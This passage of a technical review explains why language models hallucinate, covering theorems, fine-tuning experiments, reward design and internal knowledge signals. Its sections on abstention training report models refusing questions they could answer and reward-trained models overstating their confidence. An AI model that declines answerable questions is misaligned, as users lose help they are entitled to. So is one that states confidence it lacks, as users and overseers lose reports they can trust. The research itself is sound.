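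Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This slightly overstates the theorem and could be misleading. The percentages refer to statements, not people, so a celebrity counts as many times as the text mentions her birthday. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the error rate will be higher. The 20% is only an illustration, not a measurement of any real collection of text.

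Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model produces such statements about as often as they appear in the text, and people who write about a birthday usually know the date. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the example of a sentence that starts to list the names of some fictional elves, which is unlikely to end with the writer admitting to not knowing them.

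### How realistic are the assumptions?

Treating answers as random and independent is a good approximation for birthdays but not for many other facts. Ilse Varnhout's name makes some birthplaces much more likely than others, so a model can do better than guessing evenly among all the world's towns. A model can also combine facts it learned separately. The theorem's minimum error rate would be too high for facts like these.

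The bound is also useless when a question has very few possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/|E_c| is 2 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

The theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording, which is reasonable if everyone writes dates in the same format. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can take many forms, though they don't prove it. Different wordings also make it hard to count singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training text. If an obituary and a family-history page give the same birthday in different words, software that compares sentences would count two singletons instead of one fact that appears twice. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which increases the number of singletons.

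The result assumes that the training data contains no errors and that users' questions follow the same distribution as that data. Both assumptions make the result stronger, because real text contains mistakes that have no obvious reason to make a model more truthful, and unfamiliar questions should usually be harder.

For facts that are close to random, the theorem probably gives a conservative lower bound on the error rate. Its general conclusion is more certain than any specific percentage. Cleaning the training text can't supply facts missing from it, and training a model only to match that text doesn't reward it for abstaining more often than the text's writers did.

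### Testing the link between rare facts and hallucination

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experiments on the theory. It uses the 2023 version of the bound, in which the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration, apart from small corrections.

The researchers began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. The training data were film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers varied how often facts were repeated, trained each model on a sample of 10,000, then generated 10,000 new lists from it and counted how many were false. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the hallucination rate could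 be lower than the monofact rate without violating the bound.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two sizes each of the older transformer models T5 and GPT-2 on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once.

The theory also implies that a model might hallucinate less if it became less calibrated. To test this, the researchers repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. At a monofact rate of about 28%, this reduced the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have continued to improve slowly without the repetition. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Their hallucination rates fell only when the repetition came at the start of training, and by only 8% to 10%.

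These experiments support the general link between rare facts and hallucination, but they don't confirm the formula. Miao and Kearns treated the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly, because the exact relationship varied considerably between models and datasets. The benefit of repetition is also less impressive than it sounds, because Miao and Kearns measured hallucination when the model generated statements without a prompt and could choose its own subjects. A model can improve on this measure by writing more often about the people it has seen repeatedly, which doesn't help a user who asks about someone else. The researchers warn that a model could come to favour the repeated facts.

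The study is not entirely independent of the theory's originators either. *PNAS*, which published it in 2026, lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala.

### Letter counting, invented references and copied errors

Models can make false statements even when the question contains all the information they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, and some answers were as high as 6 or 7.

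A model can miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it reads tokens rather than letters, and the word may reach it as D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a "poor model", meaning one that represents the problem badly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example of errors that more training data would never fix. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model has to make the same prediction for each. If both sentences are equally common and these are the only possible endings, it will be wrong at least half the time.

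The general bound for a question with C possible answers, exactly one of them correct, is

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt

where opt is the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate that any model of that type could achieve. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so err is at least 1/2. This result doesn't depend on calibration.

The singleton theorem does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. A paper's title usually appears on the author's website, in indexes and in other papers' references, so the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that invented references are another case of a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, given the evidence that models have limited room for facts and can't always recall the ones they have stored.

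Models also copy errors from their training text, such as the superstition about broken mirrors that Lin and colleagues found in GPT-3. The theorem doesn't cover these errors because it assumes that the training text is true. Correcting the text would help with copied errors, but it wouldn't supply Kalai's birthday or teach a model to count letters.

The preprint mentions two further causes. One is that a question may differ substantially from the training text. For example, questions about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may seldom appear in that text, and some models may get them wrong. The other is that the answer may be too hard to compute. If a model is asked to decrypt a message and can't, "I don't know" is a valid response.

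### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* states that its result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable, but their arguments differ in what they assume and how much they prove.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues used computability theory, the study of what any computer program can do, to argue that hallucination is inevitable. They count an output as a hallucination whenever it differs from the correct answer, so abstaining also counts as a failure if a correct answer exists. They number all possible language models and a list of questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as anything other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one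 question. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how often a model would be wrong about ordinary questions, because it relies on correct answers chosen specifically to make the models wrong.

Another argument is that models face a trade-off between avoiding errors and producing a wide range of output. As Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a program that sees only valid sentences from an unknown language, and gets no feedback on its mistakes, can eventually produce new sentences that are all valid. Earlier work had shown that such a program can't always identify the language. Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) explored what a program must give up to avoid invalid output. According to Kalai and colleagues, these studies show that for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some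 invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model that avoids errors may therefore have to leave out many true statements.

Kalai and Vempala argue that generating one token at a time is not a statistical restriction, because any distribution over whole documents can also be expressed as next-token probabilities. They are answering people who blame hallucination on this process because a model might begin a sentence that it can't finish truthfully. Miao and Kearns's experiments count against blaming only the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, as their bigram models hallucinated too. Kalai and Vempala accept that a transformer's computational limits might cause further errors, and a different design could help with problems such as letter counting.

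Kalai and colleagues think that only base models have to hallucinate, because only they have to be calibrated. In a summary for OpenAI, where three of the four worked, they write that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The preprint gives the example of a system that uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, uses a calculator to do simple sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The *Nature* version adds that a model after post-training should not hallucinate, and so should be poorly calibrated as measured by δ.

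The example refutes the strongest version of the claim that hallucination is inevitable, but this system would make a poor general assistant. An uncalibrated model can avoid hallucination but doesn't always, since the model in the earlier table that always gave the same wrong dates was also uncalibrated and was wrong a fifth of the time.

Das and Srivastava define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Using some of the assumptions from the 2023 paper, they prove that a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone can't prevent this.

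The result depends largely on the framework's assumptions that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that true statements are very rare among all possible ones. Almost any new statement is therefore false by assumption. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but a real model can also produce a correct sum that it has never seen. The result doesn't conflict with the reply from Kalai and colleagues, because a model that abstained instead of making up new facts would not be innovating in the harmful sense.

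The disagreement is therefore mostly about what people expect a model to do. A calibrated model will make errors if it answers questions about arbitrary facts, but a model can avoid them by abstaining. None of these theorems shows how many correct answers a useful assistant would have to give up to avoid wrong ones. The database in the example can give every answer it holds because it can look up whether an entry exists, but a language model has to learn when to abstain in some other way.

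## How fine-tuning teaches a model to answer or to abstain (2023–2026)

Developers usually begin post-training with examples of questions and good answers. In a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that such examples encourage hallucination even when every answer is correct.

### Correct answers that teach guessing

According to The Decoder's report of the talk, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off it. Suppose the fine-tuning data asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi". The model almost certainly has this fact from pretraining, so the example teaches it to output what it has stored. Now suppose the data asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the answer *Solo*, but the model has never learned about that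 film. The answer is true, but the model has no stored fact to read off, so the example teaches it to produce a plausible title. The person who wrote the answer couldn't have prevented this, because they don't know which facts the model has stored.

The computer scientist Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise the answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise, which is the purpose of fine-tuning, and learn to make things up. He saw the same problem in fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's output, which was popular at the time. The smaller model would copy answers it had no basis for and refusals to questions it could have answered.

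Schulman's remedy was to use examples to teach the model how to express doubt or challenge a premise, then reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so trainers don't need to know in advance what the model knows.

Some readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced. One asked why fine-tuning all the weights wouldn't simply add *Solo* to the model's knowledge, as pretraining would have done, a question that needed an experiment to answer. Another cited OpenAI's own paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which supervised fine-tuning made models hallucinate less than both base models and models that also had reinforcement learning. That result is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because the prompts in those tasks supplied the text. The tasks therefore tested faithfulness to a source, while Schulman was talking about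 answers from memory.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) experimented on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. To establish what the model knew, they prompted it with each question using ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set, they recorded the answer it gave when it always took the most probable token, plus 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories and fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of them.

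The last two columns of the table give accuracy on a common test set after fine-tuning on a single category. Short training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. Long training lasted 50 passes.

| Category | When the original model was right | Share of questions | Example | Accuracy, short training | Accuracy, long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
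| Highly known | Always, taking the most probable tokens | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes, taking the most probable tokens | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only in some random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never | 36% | Where is Benedict located? | 37.5% | 25.8% |

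The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training on a mixture stopped at its best point, the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. The unknown examples did harm when training continued past that point. With an even mixture of known and unknown examples, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the training set, by which time the model had learned all of it.

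A simple formula fitted the results quite well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown and the model goes from learning none of that half to all of it, the formula predicts a loss of 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The drop from 43.0% to 38.8% is the same size, but the match is partly luck because the model had already learned a few of the unknown facts at its best point.

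The model also lost facts it had known well. After short training on unknown facts alone, it answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly, but after long training it answered only 55.8% correctly. Accuracy also fell on some kinds of fact that were absent from the fine-tuning data, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming an organisation's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's view, because the model seemed to have picked up a general habit of answering without a basis.

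Fine-tuning on "maybe known" facts gave the highest accuracy, better than fine-tuning on highly known facts, because it helped the model with other facts that it recalled only some of the time. So fine-tuning does more than set the style of an answer.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the damage in three newer open models but explains it differently from Gekhman's earlier paper. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on facts the model had always got right before fine-tuning peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the fine-tuning data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

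To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random codes never lowered it by more than 4 points at any scale. This difference counted against two explanations. If a habit of guessing caused the damage, they reasoned, the kind of name shouldn't matter, since the facts were unknown either way. If the model was running out of room, only the number of facts should matter.

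Their explanation treats a stored fact as a link from a vector for the subject to a vector for the answer. Training that links Bergadena to Greece changes weights that also link Milan to Italy. To a first approximation,

push of Milan towards Greece = (size of the update) × (similarity of the vectors for Bergadena and Milan)

A random code has a vector less like Milan's than a city-like name does, so learning it does less harm. With 10,000 new facts, the model lost 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two kinds of name that mixed code with city-like parts, and 10.3 for city-like names.

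This is strong evidence that interference between similar names makes a model forget, but weaker evidence against Schulman's view. Kaplan and colleagues tested the model only on facts it had once known, so they could not have seen whether it guessed more about facts it never knew. A model could also learn to invent countries for strange codes without doing the same for ordinary names.

The paper's remedies are useful whichever explanation is right. Self-distillation penalizes the model when its output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many of the new facts, and the loss of old ones shrank from about 15 points to about 2. Updating only the attention layers let the model learn the question format but almost none of the new facts. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a real set of instructions and responses, where the drop from the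 peak was 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

### Imitating the answers to unfamiliar examples

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how a fine-tuned model responds to questions it could never have answered. They propose that when a model cannot connect an unfamiliar question with its answer, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It learns a single blind guess, the distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples, and falls back on that guess for unfamiliar questions later.

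They tested this on Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half of those answers were B and half were C. The two resulting models both favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the evenly spread answers drifted towards 25% for each letter, and the other drifted towards 50% B and 50% C.

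For open questions from TriviaQA, the quiz set used in earlier closed-book tests, they prepared three versions of the training data:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers scattered at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions, the model also abstained, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

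The scattered version matters most because it shows that a model doesn't learn when to abstain just from seeing enough refusals. The refusals have to be attached to questions that this particular model can't answer. If the fine-tuning data gives the correct birthplaces of many obscure people, Kang's account predicts that the model will name a town for Ilse Varnhout, probably a believable one. Schulman predicted something similar, but "imitating" describes it better than "guessing" because what the model imitates depends on the examples.

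### What rewards do to confidence

Schulman hoped that reinforcement learning would teach models when to express doubt. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, showed that it can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are correct. On part of a multiple-choice exam, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 after reinforcement learning.

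For example, suppose the made-up probabilities for Varnhout's birthplace, 12% for Ghent and 9% for Utrecht, are also the chances that each town is right. Pretraining favours keeping those probabilities. But if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the model maximises its average reward by always answering Ghent, because moving any probability to Utrecht or "I don't know" lowers the average. Repeated samples would then all give Ghent, even though it has only a 12% chance of being right.

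Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, looked for this effect in open-ended answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning (so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same) and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions and found that base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered directly, but instruction-tuned models were not.

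Their explanation for the base models builds on work by Błasiok and colleagues that links calibration to a model's loss, and it resembles the reasoning of Kalai and colleagues. If a model's samples agree 70% of the time on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, making those answers less probable would reduce its loss, so pretraining should already have done it. This requires the model to have some estimate of its answer before it begins to write. Base models that reasoned step by step were also poorly calibrated, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause of poor calibration. This result fits the explanation, because those models' answers depended on steps they had not yet written.

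The confidence that a model states in words can also be unreliable. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. Two models that had only supervised fine-tuning used much of the scale, while versions also trained with reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation gave ratings mostly near the top.

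Leng and colleagues then examined the reward models, which stand in for human judgement during training. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, whether the response was good or bad. Schulman had worried about something similar in human ratings, which he said capture "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also noted that a rating of which answer is better doesn't show by how much.

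To correct this bias, Leng and colleagues trained a reward model further so that high confidence raised the score of good responses and lowered the score of bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with this reward model had a calibration error 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than one trained with the usual reward model.

### Labelling the unknown questions

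The most direct way to teach abstention follows from Kang's experiments, although Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had proposed it earlier. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a large set of questions whose answers the developers have.
2. Separate the questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong.
3. Keep the correct answers to the first group, and replace the answers to the second with a refusal such as "I don't know".
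4. Fine-tune the model on both groups together.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the same procedure to models that can consult retrieved documents, and pairs the refusal with questions the model can't answer even with those documents.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced every unknown answer in the even mixture with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model answered was 61.8%, and it was still 61.8% after long training. This relabelling prevented the damage from long training, but the result doesn't settle the dispute over what causes the damage, because relabelling removes both the encouragement to guess and the new facts that might interfere with old ones.

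The 61.8% accuracy makes the model look better than it is, since it could skip the hard questions and answered only 58.7% of the total. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, and declined 41. The model without relabelling gave 43 right answers and 57 wrong ones. Abstention training therefore prevented about 35 wrong answers but lost about 7 right ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad a wrong answer is, which developers have to express as a number when they use reinforcement learning.

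### When guessing stops paying

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right if it answers. If the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are R, W and A, answering earns more on average when

p × R + (1 − p) × W > A, or p > (A − W) / (R − W)

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (0 + 3) / (2 + 3), or 60%. Answering "Ghent" with a 12% chance of being right scores 2 × 0.12 − 3 × 0.88 = −2.4 on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores +0.5 on average, so the model should give it.

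In another experiment, abstaining also scored −3, the same as a wrong answer. This lowers the confidence threshold for answering to zero. Even an answer with a 12% chance of being right is worth giving, because its expected score of −2.4 is better than −3.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays when p is above | Ghent, at 12% | An answer at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Answer | Answer |
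| +2 | −3 | −3 | 0% | Answer | Answer |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% | Abstain | Answer |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | 60% | Abstain | Answer |

As the arithmetic suggests, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed on unfamiliar questions, while the one that lost nothing abstained. A reward that gives no more for "I don't know" than for an error will train a model not to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues argue that much of post-training does this.

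Under the same rewards (+2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), Gekhman's model that answered everything would score about −85 per 100 questions, and the model trained on relabelled data about +5. If only right answers counted, the model that answered everything would score higher, 43 to 36.

*TruthRL* (2025) uses a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It samples several responses to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If three responses are wrong and one is an abstention, the average is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely. With a two-way reward that treats abstentions as errors, all four would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. If two responses are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is +0.25, so the abstention becomes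 less likely.

The three-way reward encourages the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right, without anyone labelling either kind in advance. In the *TruthRL* experiments, the two-way reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-way reward kept it at a meaningful level.

Goldberg had suggested this kind of reward in 2023, with a high score for right answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors. He also pointed out that if a model never says "I don't know", there are no abstentions to reinforce, so training has to start with some supervised examples of abstaining. Even then, the model may learn to abstain too often.

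### Rewarding an honest percentage

A fixed threshold is awkward for a general assistant, because a wrong date matters less in a pub quiz than in a medical history. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to give an answer and a numerical confidence, so the user can choose the threshold. Their reward combines correctness with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

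If the model states a confidence q when its real chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

The average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence, q, equals the chance of being right, p. For Ghent, which has a 12% chance of being right, the average penalty is about 0.11 if the model states 12% and about 0.71 if it states 90%. The model also can't improve its score by choosing a less likely answer that it is sure is wrong. A right answer earns 1 point, so when q equals p the average total is p − p(1 − p), or p², which is highest for the most probable answer.

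Damani and colleagues report that this training substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, both on tasks like those in the training data and on others. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and separate classifiers trained to assign confidence afterwards.

The choice of reward function affects how overconfident a model is. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) orders several reward functions from those expected to produce overconfidence to those expected to produce underconfidence. In small Qwen and Gemma models, overconfidence generally decreased in that order. The exception was one model on one set of mathematics problems, where many responses were in an invalid format.

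None of this puts Varnhout's birthplace into the model. "Ghent, 12%" is still wrong most of the time, but it warns the reader.

### Long answers

A model's biography of a person usually mixes true and false details. Replacing it all with "I don't know" would discard what the model does know, and writing a shorter biography of each person, limited to what the model knows, would take a lot of work. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. By the same arithmetic as before, including a detail raises the expected reward only if the detail is more than 60% likely to be true.

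Checking every fact during training was too slow, so a reward model estimated the scores, and reward models can be wrong about unfamiliar subjects too. When Kang and colleagues trained one on text from GPT-3.5, it greatly overestimated the scores of responses about obscure people and films. Its training data included high scores for claims it could not judge, and it had learned to score such claims highly.

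They trained another on text from the same Llama model that it was built on. Subjects unfamiliar to the reward model were then unfamiliar to the writer as well, so the writer had mostly got them wrong, and the reward model learned to score them low. The results, as the average share of facts that were true, were:

| | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5 text | Reward model trained on the model's own text |
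|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The best version made far fewer false claims without making fewer true ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The version with the cautious reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is wrong only about the format.

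### Refusing too much, and refusing elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues described refusal as a "meta-skill" that carried over to tasks outside the training data. Later results make this look optimistic. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) used R-Tuning to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on TriviaQA alone, then tested it on TriviaQA and three other datasets. They compared this with prompting the model to abstain when uncertain.

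The answering score in the table is higher when the model still correctly answers more of the questions it originally got right, and when its answers are more reliable. The abstention score is higher when the model declines more of the questions it originally got wrong, and when more of its refusals are justified. The combined score is low if either the answering score or the abstention score is low.

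| Test set | Answering: prompt | Answering: R-Tuning | Abstention: prompt | Abstention: R-Tuning | Combined: prompt | Combined: R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.7 | 77.3 | 35.3 | 71.6 | 48.8 | 74.4 |
| Natural Questions | 61.4 | 47.0 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| SciQ | 83.3 | 69.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 63.5 |
| SimpleQA | 14.6 | 14.6 | 64.0 | 96.1 | 23.8 | 25.4 |

On TriviaQA, training doubled the model's abstention score and hardly reduced its ability to answer questions it knew. On Natural Questions, which come from people's web searches, the model declined more of the questions it didn't know but also lost much of its ability to answer those it did know, and overall it did no better than with the prompt. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, training brought a real gain over the prompt, mainly because the prompt had hardly any effect. In Qwen3, another model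 with 8 billion parameters, the combined score rose by 12 points on TriviaQA but by less than 2 on SciQ and SimpleQA, and it fell slightly on Natural Questions.

The 96.1 on SimpleQA is hard to interpret because the questions are deliberately difficult. If a model could answer only 5% of them, it would earn an abstention score of 97 by declining every one. So the habit of refusing transferred quite well, and much better than the ability to tell which questions to refuse.

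Commercial models may face the same tradeoff. Claude Opus 4.8 gave fewer correct answers than Opus 4.6, and Li attributed the drop mainly to refusals, which is consistent with this tradeoff.

An and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the labels. Sorting questions by whether the model answered correctly counts lucky guesses as known, and counts facts the model does have as unknown if it got the answer format wrong. The model is then trained on a distinction that doesn't match what it knows. Their method uses a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and keeps only the 25% of training questions on which the classifier is most certain. With this method, Llama's answering score on SciQ recovered from 69.9 to 81.9, while its abstention score stayed about the same. On Natural Questions, its answering score rose from 47.0 to 54.0, still well below the 61.4 it reached with a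 prompt and no training.

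## What happens inside a model that meets a name it does not know (2022–2026)

An and colleagues used a classifier to choose training questions, relying on a difference in a model's internal activity between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Researchers have looked for such a difference since 2022 and have repeatedly found one. This makes hallucination more puzzling, because if a model's activity marks Ilse Varnhout's name as unfamiliar, the model has some basis for abstaining, yet it may still name a town.

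### Predicting success before answering

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would get a question right. The team worked mostly with base models of up to 52 billion parameters.

The researchers first showed a model a question with one of its own answers and asked whether the answer was "True" or "False". Without solved examples in the prompt, the probability it gave to "True" was usually close to 50%. Adding solved examples improved its judgments, and so did showing it several of its own attempts at the question. The answers that the largest model then rated as probably true were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

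The models' accuracy fell considerably when the researchers replaced the last option in a multiple-choice exam with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and showing the model 20 solved examples didn't help.

In the main experiment, the model had to make its prediction before it wrote any answer. The training went as follows:

1. The researchers had a model answer each question 30 times, with random sampling, and marked the answers.
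2. They added a small extra output to the network. It gives a number between 0 and 1 at the last token of the question, which they called P(IK), the probability that "I know".
3. If a question had 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, they put 20 copies of it labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data.
4. They trained the whole network to predict these labels.

If the network's prediction for that question is p, its loss is −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 20/30. Training therefore pushes P(IK) towards the share of attempts that the model gets right. But a high share doesn't always mean knowledge. Owain Evans, who co-created TruthfulQA, pointed out that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

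The table shows how well the largest model's P(IK) ranked questions, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen one it can't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A question counts as one the model can answer if more than half of the model's attempts at it were right.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
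|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well but ranked stories little better than chance. It was also poorly calibrated on new tasks, mostly because its predictions were too low, and its predictions for stories were all low. Broader training improved the ranking on school mathematics, a task neither version had trained on, but made the model overconfident there instead.

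P(IK) also changed when the prompt included a document, although the training questions came without any. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%.

P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check this, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data, then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the second got right. The second model's average was 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on the others.

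P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but the gaps are only 5 to 7 points. The test is demanding because it leaves out every question on which the models agreed. Still, much of P(IK) may come from how obscure a question looks rather than from a check of what this model has stored.

Reinforcement learning left another version of these models badly calibrated. The researchers largely fixed this on three tests by dividing all the model's scores by 2.5 before the softmax, which made its probabilities less extreme. At least in this case, post-training had distorted the model's confidence without destroying the information in it.

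*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) tests whether models can list everything they know about a topic and then stop, for example by recalling all of one person's diary entries in order. A model with no sense of how much it knows might stop too early or invent further entries. All the models that were large enough showed some sense of how much they knew.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

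Kadavath's team trained the whole network to predict whether it would answer correctly. This shows that a model can learn to make that prediction, but not that an ordinary model already has a signal of this kind or uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an existing signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

At each layer, a language model has a vector for every token, called the hidden state. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild these vectors from a large stock of fixed directions, with only a few active at a time:

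x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant vector, each d is a direction and each a is the strength of that direction, which is usually zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope it stands for something a person can recognise.

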